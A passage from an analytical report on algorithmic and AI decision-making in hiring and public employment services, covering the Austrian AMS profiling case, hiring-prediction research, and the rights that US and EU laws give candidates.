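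A person's group affected the help they could get. The high group was to get quick placement and the medium group intensive support of every kind, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account. The low group could use 90% to 95% of the measures but not expensive specialist training. Whoever assigned the group was therefore making a decision, in this report's sense, at least for people in the low group who wanted that training. In a law article on the case, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) see risks to transparency and procedural fairness as well as to data protection.

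The AMS maintained that its caseworkers made the decisions. They were to treat the score as a starting point and discuss it with the jobseeker. They could also take into account motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which the model left out. If the jobseeker disagreed with the caseworker's assessment, the caseworker had to record the disagreement.

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. It considered the existing law too general to authorise this kind of profiling. It also thought the system made automated decisions under Article 22, because only internal guidelines gave caseworkers the final say, and nobody outside could enforce them. The authority could not rule out that some caseworkers would rely on the score alone, and it thought shorter consultations made this more likely.

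The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions without any human intervention, and the guidelines left the decision to caseworkers. The court thought it did not have to answer the separate question of whether caseworkers would follow the guidelines. Its ruling reflected the simplest form of the view that software may advise but a person must decide.

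The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling before deciding. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after that ruling, it overturned the lower court. It held that if the score decisively determined a jobseeker's group, and the group significantly affected the jobseeker, then the score was itself the decision. This was so even though the caseworkers had the final say, as the bank had in SCHUFA. The training and guidelines might show that caseworkers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the caseworkers could still rely on it decisively.

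The AMS ruling extended the reasoning in SCHUFA. In that case, one company calculated the score and another acted on it, so each could send the borrower to the other for an explanation. The AMS did both, but the court still held that formally separating the score from the decision did not settle whether the score was itself a decision.

The court found that the law allowed the AMS to use the data to assess people's prospects. But the statute that governs the AMS did not authorise automated decisions of this kind, so if the system decisively influenced caseworkers' decisions, it would be unlawful unless the AMS had another legal basis. The lower court had never established what else caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the court sent the case back without ruling the system unlawful.

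On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS, this time after examining what caseworkers were supposed to do. PPC Land reports the court's reasons. An interview always came before the assessment. Caseworkers could see why the system had assigned someone to a group, could ask a specialist in their office to check the assignment, and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS also tracked corrections so that it could step in if caseworkers routinely accepted the score.

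The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry by the EU agency Eurofound. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports continued use of the system, but the AMS had already deleted everything it had developed because of the ban, as its head, Johannes Kopf, explains in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Nearly all of the investment of about €2.5 million was lost. Kopf said that the AMS would not revive the system.

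The case supports the AMS's position less strongly than the outcome suggests. The authority banned the system for lack of a legal basis, and added that caseworkers might rely on the score alone. The court found no sign that they would. Neither had observed caseworkers using the system under the compulsory scheme, because that scheme never began. The reasons that PPC Land quotes concern instructions, training and monitoring, and do not include how often caseworkers departed from the score. If monitoring had later shown that caseworkers accepted 98% of scores, the finding that the score was not decisive would have been much harder to defend.

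Under the AI Act, a similar system that counted as AI and fell under one of the listed uses would be high-risk regardless of the caseworkers' role. None of the four exemptions would apply, because the system profiles people. An employment service could still use it if it met the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Austrian model may not have counted as AI. Kopf called it "regression calculations" and said that today one would probably use AI instead.

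### Job suggestions and rejections under the same rules

Critics can object that this view treats helpful suggestions like rejections. A site that suggests five vacancies to an unemployed electrician takes nothing away, because the electrician can ignore them and keep searching. Yet if the suggestions count as recruitment, the site needs documentation, risk management and trained overseers, much like a firm that rejects applicants by score. A small job board might decide that the feature is not worth the trouble, and jobseekers would lose useful help because of a rule meant to protect them.

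Defenders reply that high-risk systems are regulated, not forbidden. The European Commission makes this point in its draft and expects the duties to increase trust in such systems and so encourage their use. Suggestions can also do harm that jobseekers have no way to notice. In the earlier invented example, a site was ten times as likely to show a vacancy to one jobseeker as to another who was equally suitable. Being free to ignore suggestions does little for someone who never sees the good ones, so a duty to test the system for such gaps would help more.

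This is a good reply for the AI Act, though it does not show that the benefits of the duties exceed their cost for a small job board. It works less well for Article 22, under which a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The AMS lost its system because of a ban that a court annulled five years later. To avoid the same risk, a public service needs either a law that authorises the system in advance, with safeguards, or good evidence that its caseworkers do not simply follow the score.

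One way to narrow the view is to ask who receives the recommendation. A ranking goes to a recruiter and affects candidates who never see it, whereas a suggested vacancy goes to the person it concerns. Lighter duties for suggestions that jobseekers can freely ignore would meet much of the objection. But lighter duties would not suit an employment service that expects jobseekers to act on its suggestions, because someone who could lose benefits by ignoring a suggestion is not really free to ignore it.

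## The view that the more accurate judge should decide, even if it is software

Supporters of the first two views disagree about when safeguards should apply, but both assume that involving a person protects the candidate. Supporters of the third view argue that this depends on how well the person judges, and that software should decide if it picks suitable people more often than recruiters do. The oldest evidence for this view comes from personnel psychology and has little to do with AI.

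### Formula against judgement

Psychologists who study hiring distinguish collecting information about a candidate from combining it. Suppose an employer has a test score, an interview rating and a work sample for each candidate. A manager can weigh these mentally, perhaps relying more on the interview for one candidate and more on the test for another. Or the employer can apply the same formula to everyone, such as a simple average.

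Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared the two methods. They measured each method's validity, the correlation between its predictions and what people later achieved. A validity of 0 means the predictions are useless, and 1 means they are perfect.

| Outcome predicted | Validity of formula | Validity of judgement |
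|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of .44 means that when an employer compares two random people, the one with the higher prediction is the better worker about 65% of the time. With a validity of .28, the figure is 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

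The gap for job performance may be smaller than the table shows. Weighting the nine samples that Kuncel and colleagues list for this outcome by size gives about .38 for the formula, rather than .44, and .28 for judgement, as reported. The formula still did better in all nine samples, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula used.

Inconsistency is the likely reason experts predict less accurately than formulas. Experts give the same evidence different weight from one candidate to the next, which usually makes their predictions worse. Kuncel and colleagues review earlier research which found that a formula using an expert's own average weights predicts better than the expert does.

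Defenders of human judgement argue that a formula goes out of date when a job changes, and that small firms have too little data to build one. Kuncel and colleagues answer that these formulas still work well when the ideal weights shift somewhat. A small firm can take its weights from published research or ask several experts to set them in advance.

These results favour having people assess candidates and a formula add up the scores, which is narrower than handing hiring over to software. Many of the formulas were simple averages, and much of their input came from people, such as interview ratings and assessors' marks for practical exercises. A recruiter or a program that sifts CVs has much less information about each candidate.

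### Software that could grant interviews but not refuse them

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports a field experiment on CV screening at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict which applicants would get an offer. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%.

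Half of the 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, while the other half went to human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment, so the interviewers could not favour or penalise the software's choices.

The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The remaining 30% or so are the most informative, because the software chose them and the screeners would have rejected them. Of these candidates, 37% passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the software and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, based on the lines of code they added and deleted, which Cowgill calls a rudimentary measure.

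This is good evidence for letting software overrule a rejection, but much weaker evidence for letting it reject people, because nobody in the experiment lost an interview over a low score. People still conducted the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

The paper is unfinished. The 2020 draft has placeholders where some results should be, and its sections about which candidates gained and why contain only headings. Cowgill's CV (2026) doesn't list the paper as published, under review or in progress.

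The draft sets out a theory of when software reduces bias, which also appears in Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019). Suppose screeners dislike graduates of little-known colleges. If they reject every one, the records contain no such graduate who succeeded, and a model trained on them will keep rejecting these graduates. If the screeners are inconsistent and let a few through, the model can learn that those few did well. Inconsistency makes human judgement less accurate, but it also provides the data that allows the software to correct the screeners' bias.

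The theory raises two problems for this view. If interviewers also mark these graduates down heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among screeners will help, and the software can only entrench the bias. Once software screens consistently, it also ends the accidental experiments it learned from.

### A bonus for uncertain candidates

One solution is to experiment on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the company hired about 10% of those interviewed.

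The researchers built two models from the applications of 2016 and 2017 and used them to choose interviewees from those of 2018 and early 2019. A standard model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for people whose characteristics are rare in the model's training data. In an invented example, the first applicant has a common background, an estimated chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. The second has an unusual background, an estimated chance of 9% and an uncertainty of 4 points. The standard model picks the first applicant, but the exploring model scores them at about 14 and 17 and picks the second.

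The bonus shrinks as the model learns. If the company interviews more people like the second applicant and the estimate stays at 9%, the uncertainty might fall to 1 point and the score to about 11. The exploring model would then rank the first applicant higher. If these people do better than expected, the estimate rises and they keep getting interviews even without the bonus. The standard model would rarely select them, so the company might never learn that they do better than expected.

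Li and colleagues estimate these results for the same number of interviews:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Later hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models seem to achieve a higher hiring rate than the recruiters, but the exploring model raises the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees while the standard model lowers it. A company that chose on accuracy alone would pick the standard model and more than halve that share. The exploring model used race and gender as inputs, which discrimination law may not allow. Without those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell slightly.

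The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because neither model chose real interviewees. Li and colleagues knew the outcomes only for applicants who got an interview, and used these to infer the outcomes for similar applicants who did not. This works if recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised fields.

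A second test relies less on that assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were more lenient than others, so some applicants got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. Among these borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the standard model and 5.6% of those with below-median scores. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%.

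Both gaps favour the models, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The test also compares the upper and lower halves of borderline cases, not each model's top choices, so it does not contradict the threefold gain. Still, the result is a reason to treat that gain with caution until a company tries the models in a live experiment.

### One matchmaker for the whole labour market

Taken to its limit, this view leads to a system that predicts how well everyone would do in every job. An article published by the Rotterdam School of Management describes such systems, which would combine people's work histories with other personal data, including social media activity. The idea of predicting performance in any job from enough data on people and occupations dates from the 1950s, when researchers called it "synthetic validity".

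The article cites an unpublished simulation of the US labour market, by the same authors, which found that better matching would raise GDP by between 3.7% and 9.5%, or $517 billion to $1,319 billion. According to the article, the techniques are available now, but the result depends on the matching system and on the model's assumptions, which it doesn't list. The dollar figures imply an economy of about $14 trillion, less than half the size of the current US economy, so the simulation may use old data or cover only part of the economy.

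Others cannot judge whether the estimate is reasonable without knowing its assumptions. An important assumption would be how much a person's abilities differ from job to job. When one hospital hires a better nurse, another may lose that nurse, so the gain to the economy is not simply the sum of the gains to individual employers. The economy gains only if people move to jobs where they add more.

Suppose Ana would produce 10 units a day as a nurse and 8 as a clerk, while Ben would produce 9 as a nurse and 4 as a clerk. A hospital that predicts this accurately hires Ana as its nurse, Ben becomes the clerk, and together they produce 14 units. If they swap jobs, they produce 17. The matchmaker would therefore make Ana the clerk even though she is the better nurse, whether or not she likes office work.

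Similar doubts arose earlier, when the US Employment Service promoted a system that used ability tests to refer jobseekers to employers, partly by citing specific estimates of its economic benefits. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accepts that an employer who can choose among applicants gains from testing, but questions how large the gains would be for that employer or for the whole economy.

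The Rotterdam article also warns that most workers might see little of the gain, that international competition could push down wages in expensive regions, and that matchmakers might treat labour more like a commodity and expand the gig economy. Its most serious concern is about people for whom the system finds no suitable work. At present, someone whom one employer rejects can hope that the next will judge them differently, but that hope would be hard to keep up if every employer used the same forecast.

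Whoever ran the matchmaker might also have reasons to match people badly. Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman (2025) studied advertising on a large job platform in an experiment with 465,000 employers. When the platform moved workers with paid memberships to the top of search results, those workers got more attention from employers, but overall hiring fell by 0.9%.

### What "more accurate" measures

All this evidence depends on what the researchers count as success. Li and colleagues count an applicant as good if the company makes an offer and the applicant accepts it. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data have performance ratings. Among hired workers with ratings, those with higher model scores had somewhat better ratings or promotion rates in some comparisons. Those whom recruiters tended to favour were less likely to get top ratings. The researchers warn that results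 from such a small, selected group can prove little.

Using managers' ratings does not remove the problem, because managers may be prejudiced too. If they underrate older workers, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will learn to score older applicants lower, even those who would do the job well.

Employers also never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, reduces this problem by tracking applicants' later employment, wherever they ended up. It found that an AI assessment predicted their success much better than human recruiters did. This is stronger evidence than a single employer's records, although success elsewhere also depends on what other employers think of a person.

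Even a perfect forecast of performance leaves out most of what jobseekers want. Sandra Roest, who manages personnel data at the Dutch postal company PostNL, points out in the Rotterdam article that someone may want to deliver mail because they like being outdoors, or because the hours let them collect their children from school. Such priorities change over a lifetime. A system that predicts who will deliver the most letters has no information about these priorities unless jobseekers provide it.

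### Errors that repeat at every employer

A system can be more accurate than the recruiters it replaces and still leave some candidates much worse off. Suppose a suitable candidate applies to five employers. Each has its own recruiter, who wrongly rejects such candidates 30% of the time, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five reject the candidate is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

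Now suppose all five employers switch to one system that wrongly rejects only 20% of suitable candidates but gives each candidate the same result everywhere. Every employer makes fewer mistakes, but a suitable candidate's chance of being rejected by all five rises from about 0.2% to 20%. Comparing accuracy one employer at a time would not reveal this increase.

Real cases lie between the two. Recruiters who share a prejudice make similar mistakes, and a vendor may train a separate model for each client. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 60% of the 100 largest US companies worked with one vendor, HireVue, but this does not show that they all used the same model or cut-off.

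Switching vendors may not help either. In a large randomised experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading AI models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. If different vendors' products run on models with the same bias, a candidate can face that bias whichever product an employer uses.

Widespread use would also reduce the gain to employers. As Li and colleagues note, a company that explores may find strong candidates whom its rivals overlook, but if every company explores, they will compete for the same people. Multiplying the benefit measured at one company by the number of companies would therefore overstate the total gain.

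### The comparison with human recruiters

Supporters of this view reply that software should be compared with the people who now judge applicants, whereas critics compare it with a perfect judge. Cowgill argues that removing all bias from software trained on past decisions is probably impossible, but that reducing the bias of the present process is often feasible. A model may mark inexperienced applicants down and still help them if recruiters marked them down more. A regulator couldn't see this from the model's weights and would have to compare the model's outcomes with the recruiters'.

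Some evidence supports this reply. In a field experiment reported by Mallory Avery of Monash University, showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in assessments that had disadvantaged women. Women were also more likely to complete their applications when they expected AI to assess them. The AI would have reduced the company's gender diversity only if it had been substantially biased against women. However, the experiment used the AI's scores to inform human evaluators, not to replace them.

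The same reply is less convincing for full automation. None of the 40 works in Zhao and Wei's September 2026 review tests usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, and none establishes that software can safely make the final decision. Supporters of this view can answer that no one has established this for human recruiters either. That is fair, but it is a reason to run more experiments, not to assume that software would pass them. The best results so far concern who gets an interview, and in Cowgill's experiment, which had the cleanest design, software could approve candidates but not reject them.

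Supporters of this view can argue that shared errors are easier to find and correct in one system than in a thousand recruiters. Researchers can repeatedly send a model the same CV under different names, and a single correction then reaches every employer that uses it. Employers could also keep some interviews for people the model is unsure about, as the exploring model does. These advantages are real, but they depend on vendors allowing such tests and on someone having a reason to run them. People the system rejected everywhere before the correction may still have lost months of work.

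People who hold this view have less to say about the difference between being a good employee and having a good life. They can reply that the software would decide only for the employer and that jobseekers could still turn down any offer. But jobseekers can choose only among the offers they receive, and an employer's forecast of their performance can't determine which offers are worth having.

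## The view that the person being matched should hold the control

People who hold the fourth view want the jobseeker or candidate to have control, because a recruiter who can overrule the software works for the employer and a caseworker works for the state. They think people should be able to find out that software is judging them, refuse its use, learn why they were turned down, correct wrong facts and take the case to a person.

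The main argument for this view is that candidates have relevant knowledge and a reason to share it. They may be the only ones who know that the software misread their CV, that a gap in it was parental leave, or that they would take lower pay for daytime hours. Speaking up may get them a job, whereas an employer with eight good interviewees gains little by finding a ninth whom the software missed.

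Such rights help only people who know about them, have time to use them and are not afraid to. Some errors also can't be detected from one person's result. If a model passes 40% of men and 30% of women, a rejected woman can't detect the gap from her own rejection, since 60% of the men were rejected too. Only someone who can compare everyone's results can find it.

Four American laws give candidates some of these rights. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the oldest. California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) and are separate from SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. The California rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), but employers have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions. Those duties generally apply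 only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to the law firm Littler.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions from 1 January 2027. It is a narrower law on notices and individual rights that replaced the state's earlier AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems. In May 2026 the AI company xAI had a legal challenge pending that could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Public Act 26-15, contains that state's employment rules. They took effect on 1 October 2026, but the duty to notify covers only tools that employers deploy from 1 October 2027.

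### Notice before use

Employers in California must tell candidates that software will help to judge them, and must do so by the time they collect the candidates' data. The notice must explain the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how it uses them, how much the decision depends on its output, and the alternative for people who opt out, according to the National Law Review.

Connecticut requires employers to give written notice before the decision, stating the tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it will analyse, where the data come from and how the tool will assess them. Applicants who deal with the software directly, for example in an automated interview, must also be told that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form.

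Candidates who are notified that software will score them can ask for an adjustment for a disability, apply elsewhere, or complain later about a process they would not otherwise have known about. The notice does not change a bad score, and it gives them little choice if every employer in the trade uses similar software.

It also misses many of the people whom software excludes. In the earlier example, the 360 people the recruiter never saw came from a CV database and had not necessarily applied to the firm. Connecticut's notice goes to employees and applicants, so someone who only has a CV in the database would probably not receive it.

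### Opting out, and how hiring tools escape it

An opt-out lets people have a decision about them made without the automated system. California requires businesses to offer at least two ways of asking for this, such as an online form and a phone number. But an employer can avoid offering an opt-out in hiring in any of three ways:

- A person takes a real part in the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, as the trade publication PYMNTS reports. A tool falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.
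- The employer offers an appeal instead. The appeal must go to a qualified person who can reverse the decision and who considers what the candidate submits.
- The tool only assesses ability. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points to a separate exception for hiring decisions. It applies if the employer uses the tool solely to assess how well the candidate could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

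Most ranking tools are meant to assess ability, which is the purpose the exception covers. The employer is the first to judge whether a tool works and whether it discriminates, and a candidate cannot easily check either. The remaining right to opt out applies only to software that decides alone, with no appeal, and that either measures something besides ability or does not work properly. An employer that also used the score to guess how long a candidate would stay might lose the exception.

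The exception for human involvement conflicts most directly with the view that candidates should hold the control. If a recruiter properly reviews the score, the rules no longer apply, so the candidate loses the notice, the right to information and the opt-out. People who want a human decision would welcome this incentive for employers to involve a recruiter, but those who want candidates to have control would object that the employer's control has replaced the candidate's.

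New York City's opt-out is weaker still. Employers must tell candidates that they can request an alternative process, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as a right to "opt out". But *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, reports that they need not provide an alternative unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Candidates can decline to apply, but that is little help to someone who needs a job.

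Opting out can also be a mistake. In Cowgill's experiment, the software chose some candidates whom human screeners would have rejected. Those candidates would have lost their interviews if they had insisted on a human. Candidates seldom know beforehand which process would treat them better, and New York's published audits don't help them find out, because no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers.

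### Explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have the employer or authority explain, after a decision, what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision was based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has a legal or similarly significant effect, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

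Article 86 applies even when a person took the decision, so it reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Because the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, candidates probably cannot make much use of it until the Act's employment rules start to apply.

In Colorado, the employer must explain a decision against a candidate without being asked. Within 30 days of the decision, it must describe in plain language what was decided and the part the software played. It must also explain how to find out the product's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The employer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the candidate it is doing so, and it doesn't have to provide product details that the developer never supplied.

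How much this helps depends on what the explanation contains. A rejected warehouse worker might learn that the software placed them 212th of 400 and that the recruiter read the first 40. That accurately describes the software's role but gives the worker nothing to act on. If they also learn that the software found no forklift licence on their CV, they can send in a copy of the licence if they have one, or take the course if they don't.

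Article 86 seems to require the second kind of explanation, since a missing licence would be a main element of the decision. Colorado's wording is vaguer, and the state's Attorney General must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to fill in the details. Even a full explanation would not show whether a forklift licence mattered for the job, or how the software treated the other 399 people, which also affected the worker's rank.

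### Correction

Candidates in Colorado who are turned down can ask how to see and correct personal data that is factually wrong. But the Colorado General Assembly specified that employers need not correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

This limit is reasonable, because without it anyone could demand a higher score just by disagreeing with theirs. But it also means that a candidate can get an error corrected without getting the decision reconsidered. Suppose the software reads six years of experience as one and gives a candidate 48 points, when the cut-off is 60. The right to correction lets the candidate have the six years restored, but the candidate needs an appeal to make the employer recalculate the score or reopen the rejection, even if the new score would be 71.

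Inferences are harder to classify. For example, the Flemish service's software infers that former truck drivers have a truck driving licence. Someone without the licence could call this a wrong fact, while an employer in Colorado might call it a prediction and refuse to change it.

Corrections also tend to come late. The employer may have filled the vacancy by the time a candidate learns of the mistake. Correcting a profile helps more when a job site or agency will reuse it for many vacancies, because one error can rule the person out of all of them.

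### Appeal to a person

Colorado's law has a demanding definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, look at the relevant primary evidence and understand the output's main factors and limitations. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". But the employer owes candidates this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define.

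A right of appeal takes much less staff time than a rule that a person must make every rejection, which matters because employers might object to the cost of reviewing rejections. If a firm rejects 360 people and a reviewer needs five minutes for each CV, reading them all takes 30 hours. If a tenth of those people appeal, the reviews take three hours. Appeals also direct the reviewer to cases in which somebody believes there was an error.

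The saving comes from the 324 people who do not appeal, and their cases are not necessarily weaker. People who are confident, well advised or fluent in the language are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals also suit hiring less well than lending. A bank can approve one more borrower, but a firm that has filled its eight interview slots must add a ninth or take one from someone who did nothing wrong. Colorado's law does not require the employer to hold the job open during an appeal.

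### What triggers the rights

The laws differ as much in which software they cover as in the rights they grant:

| Law | Software covered | Notice | Opt-out | Appeal to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (duties from 1 January 2027) | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use | Yes, with wide exceptions for hiring | Only if the employer offers it in place of the opt-out |
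| Colorado (1 January 2027) | Is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | No | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Connecticut (tools deployed from 1 October 2027) | Meaningfully alters the outcome | In writing, before the decision | No | No |
| New York City (since July 2023) | Is the only or heaviest factor, or overrules the others | Before use | Candidates may ask, but employers may refuse | No |
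| EU AI Act (employment rules from 2 December 2027) | Is high-risk | Yes | No | Not in the Act; Article 22 of the GDPR gives one in some cases |

Suppose a recruiter reads every application and combines a software score (30%), experience (35%) and a work sample (35%). California's rules would not apply, because a person weighs the evidence and decides. New York City's would not apply either, because the score is not the heaviest factor. Colorado's law would apply if the score affected the outcome, and Connecticut's would apply if the score meaningfully altered the outcome. In the EU, the tool would be high-risk whatever the weights, and a rejected candidate could probably ask for an explanation.

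Raising the score's weight to 40% and cutting the others to 30% each would bring the tool under New York City's law, even though the software would be the same. A candidate who applied to two firms that use the same product could therefore get a notice from only one of them. Neither firm has to show the candidate its weights.

Colorado's law may also exclude much of what job sites do. Its rights apply only to "consequential decisions", which do not include advertising, search or "differentiated product recommendations". A site that suggests vacancies could argue that it only searches or recommends. An agency might argue the same about searching its CV database, though less convincingly, since the search determines whom an employer can choose. The EU, by contrast, lists targeted job advertisements as high-risk.

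### New York City's test of the idea

New York City's law has been in force long enough to show how such rights work in practice. An employer whose tool "substantially assists" a hiring decision, in the sense set out in the table, must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not forbid tools that produce large differences. Its drafters relied on candidates to read the results and avoid the worst employers, and on employers to improve their tools in response.

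In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as a jobseeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, even though they had been trained in what to look for.

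These low numbers do not show that most employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have put the audit where nobody can find it, and outsiders cannot tell which. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city, which in effect gave every applicant there an opt-out.

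The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The example model that passes 40% of men and 30% of women has a ratio of 0.75. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough threshold for investigating further, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, so candidates are least likely to see the unfavourable audits, which matter most to them.

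None of the 18 employers' reports explained enough for a jobseeker to decide whether to apply. A notice can even do harm. The researchers cite earlier work in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority jobseekers.

Enforcement depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. This may be partly because the city's telephone line often failed to connect callers to the department responsible. DLA Piper reports that when the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached that department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of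 complaints.

The city's record is weak evidence against candidates' rights in general, because the city can repair a hotline. It is stronger evidence against letting employers judge whether a law covers them and relying on candidates to catch those who judge wrongly. The newer laws do not fully avoid this problem. In Colorado and Connecticut, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the notices and rights. Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for this in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court.

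Discrimination law is better suited to errors that are visible only when groups are compared. The Connecticut General Assembly barred employers from citing their use of software as a defense against a discrimination complaint. But a court may consider how well and how recently the employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to track outcomes for all candidates, which no candidate can do alone.

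### What candidates choose

Surveys suggest that many people would use an opt-out. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 66% of American adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. But when applicants in the AI interview experiment could choose between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter, 78% picked the AI.

The two results are compatible, because a person can dislike the idea of AI judging them and still prefer an interview without a human recruiter. Pew asked a general question, mostly of people who had no application at stake. The applicants in the experiment were choosing how to be interviewed, and humans still made the hiring decisions.

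Giving candidates control may not lead to more human involvement, because many of them might choose the software. Supporters of this view require only that the choice be the candidate's, so they can cite evidence that counts against requiring a human at every step.

Neither result measures how much opting out hurts a candidate's chances. California forbids employers to retaliate against applicants who use their privacy rights, but opting out can put a candidate at a disadvantage even without retaliation. If the software returns a shortlist on Monday and manual review takes two weeks, the firm may have hired someone before a person reads the candidate's CV. Recruiters might also suspect that a candidate who opted out has something to hide. To measure the effect, an employer could offer the opt-out to a random half of its applicants and compare how many in each half got interviews. Comparing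 those who opted out with those who did not would mislead, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

### When a suggestion becomes an order

An unemployed person who depends on benefits often cannot walk away from the employment service the way a candidate can walk away from an employer. Under section 10 of Austria's Unemployment Insurance Act, people lose their benefit if they refuse a suitable job that the employment service, the AMS, has referred them to. The loss lasts as long as they refuse, and at least six weeks. The minimum rises to eight weeks for a further refusal. The same penalty applies to people who deliberately spoil their chance of getting the job.

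At a hypothetical benefit of €40 a day, a jobseeker who loses six weeks of payments loses €1,680. If software picks a vacancy and a caseworker forwards it as a referral, the caseworker has received a recommendation but the jobseeker has received an order. On a job board, the same vacancy would be advice that the jobseeker could ignore.

Austrian law protects people from some bad referrals. The job must suit their physical abilities, not endanger their health, pay adequately and be within a reasonable travelling time. For the first 100 days on benefit, they can also refuse work outside their occupation if it would make returning to that occupation much harder. The AMS must waive some or all of the penalty in deserving cases, for example when the person takes another job, and people can challenge a penalty in court.

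These safeguards test whether the job was suitable, but a suitable job can still be a poor match. Suppose the software misreads an unemployed electrician's certificate and ranks a warehouse job above a better-paid one that would use their training. After the 100 days, the warehouse job may well count as suitable. An appeal against the penalty could then fail, even though the referral came from an error, because the court would examine the electrician's refusal and not the ranking.

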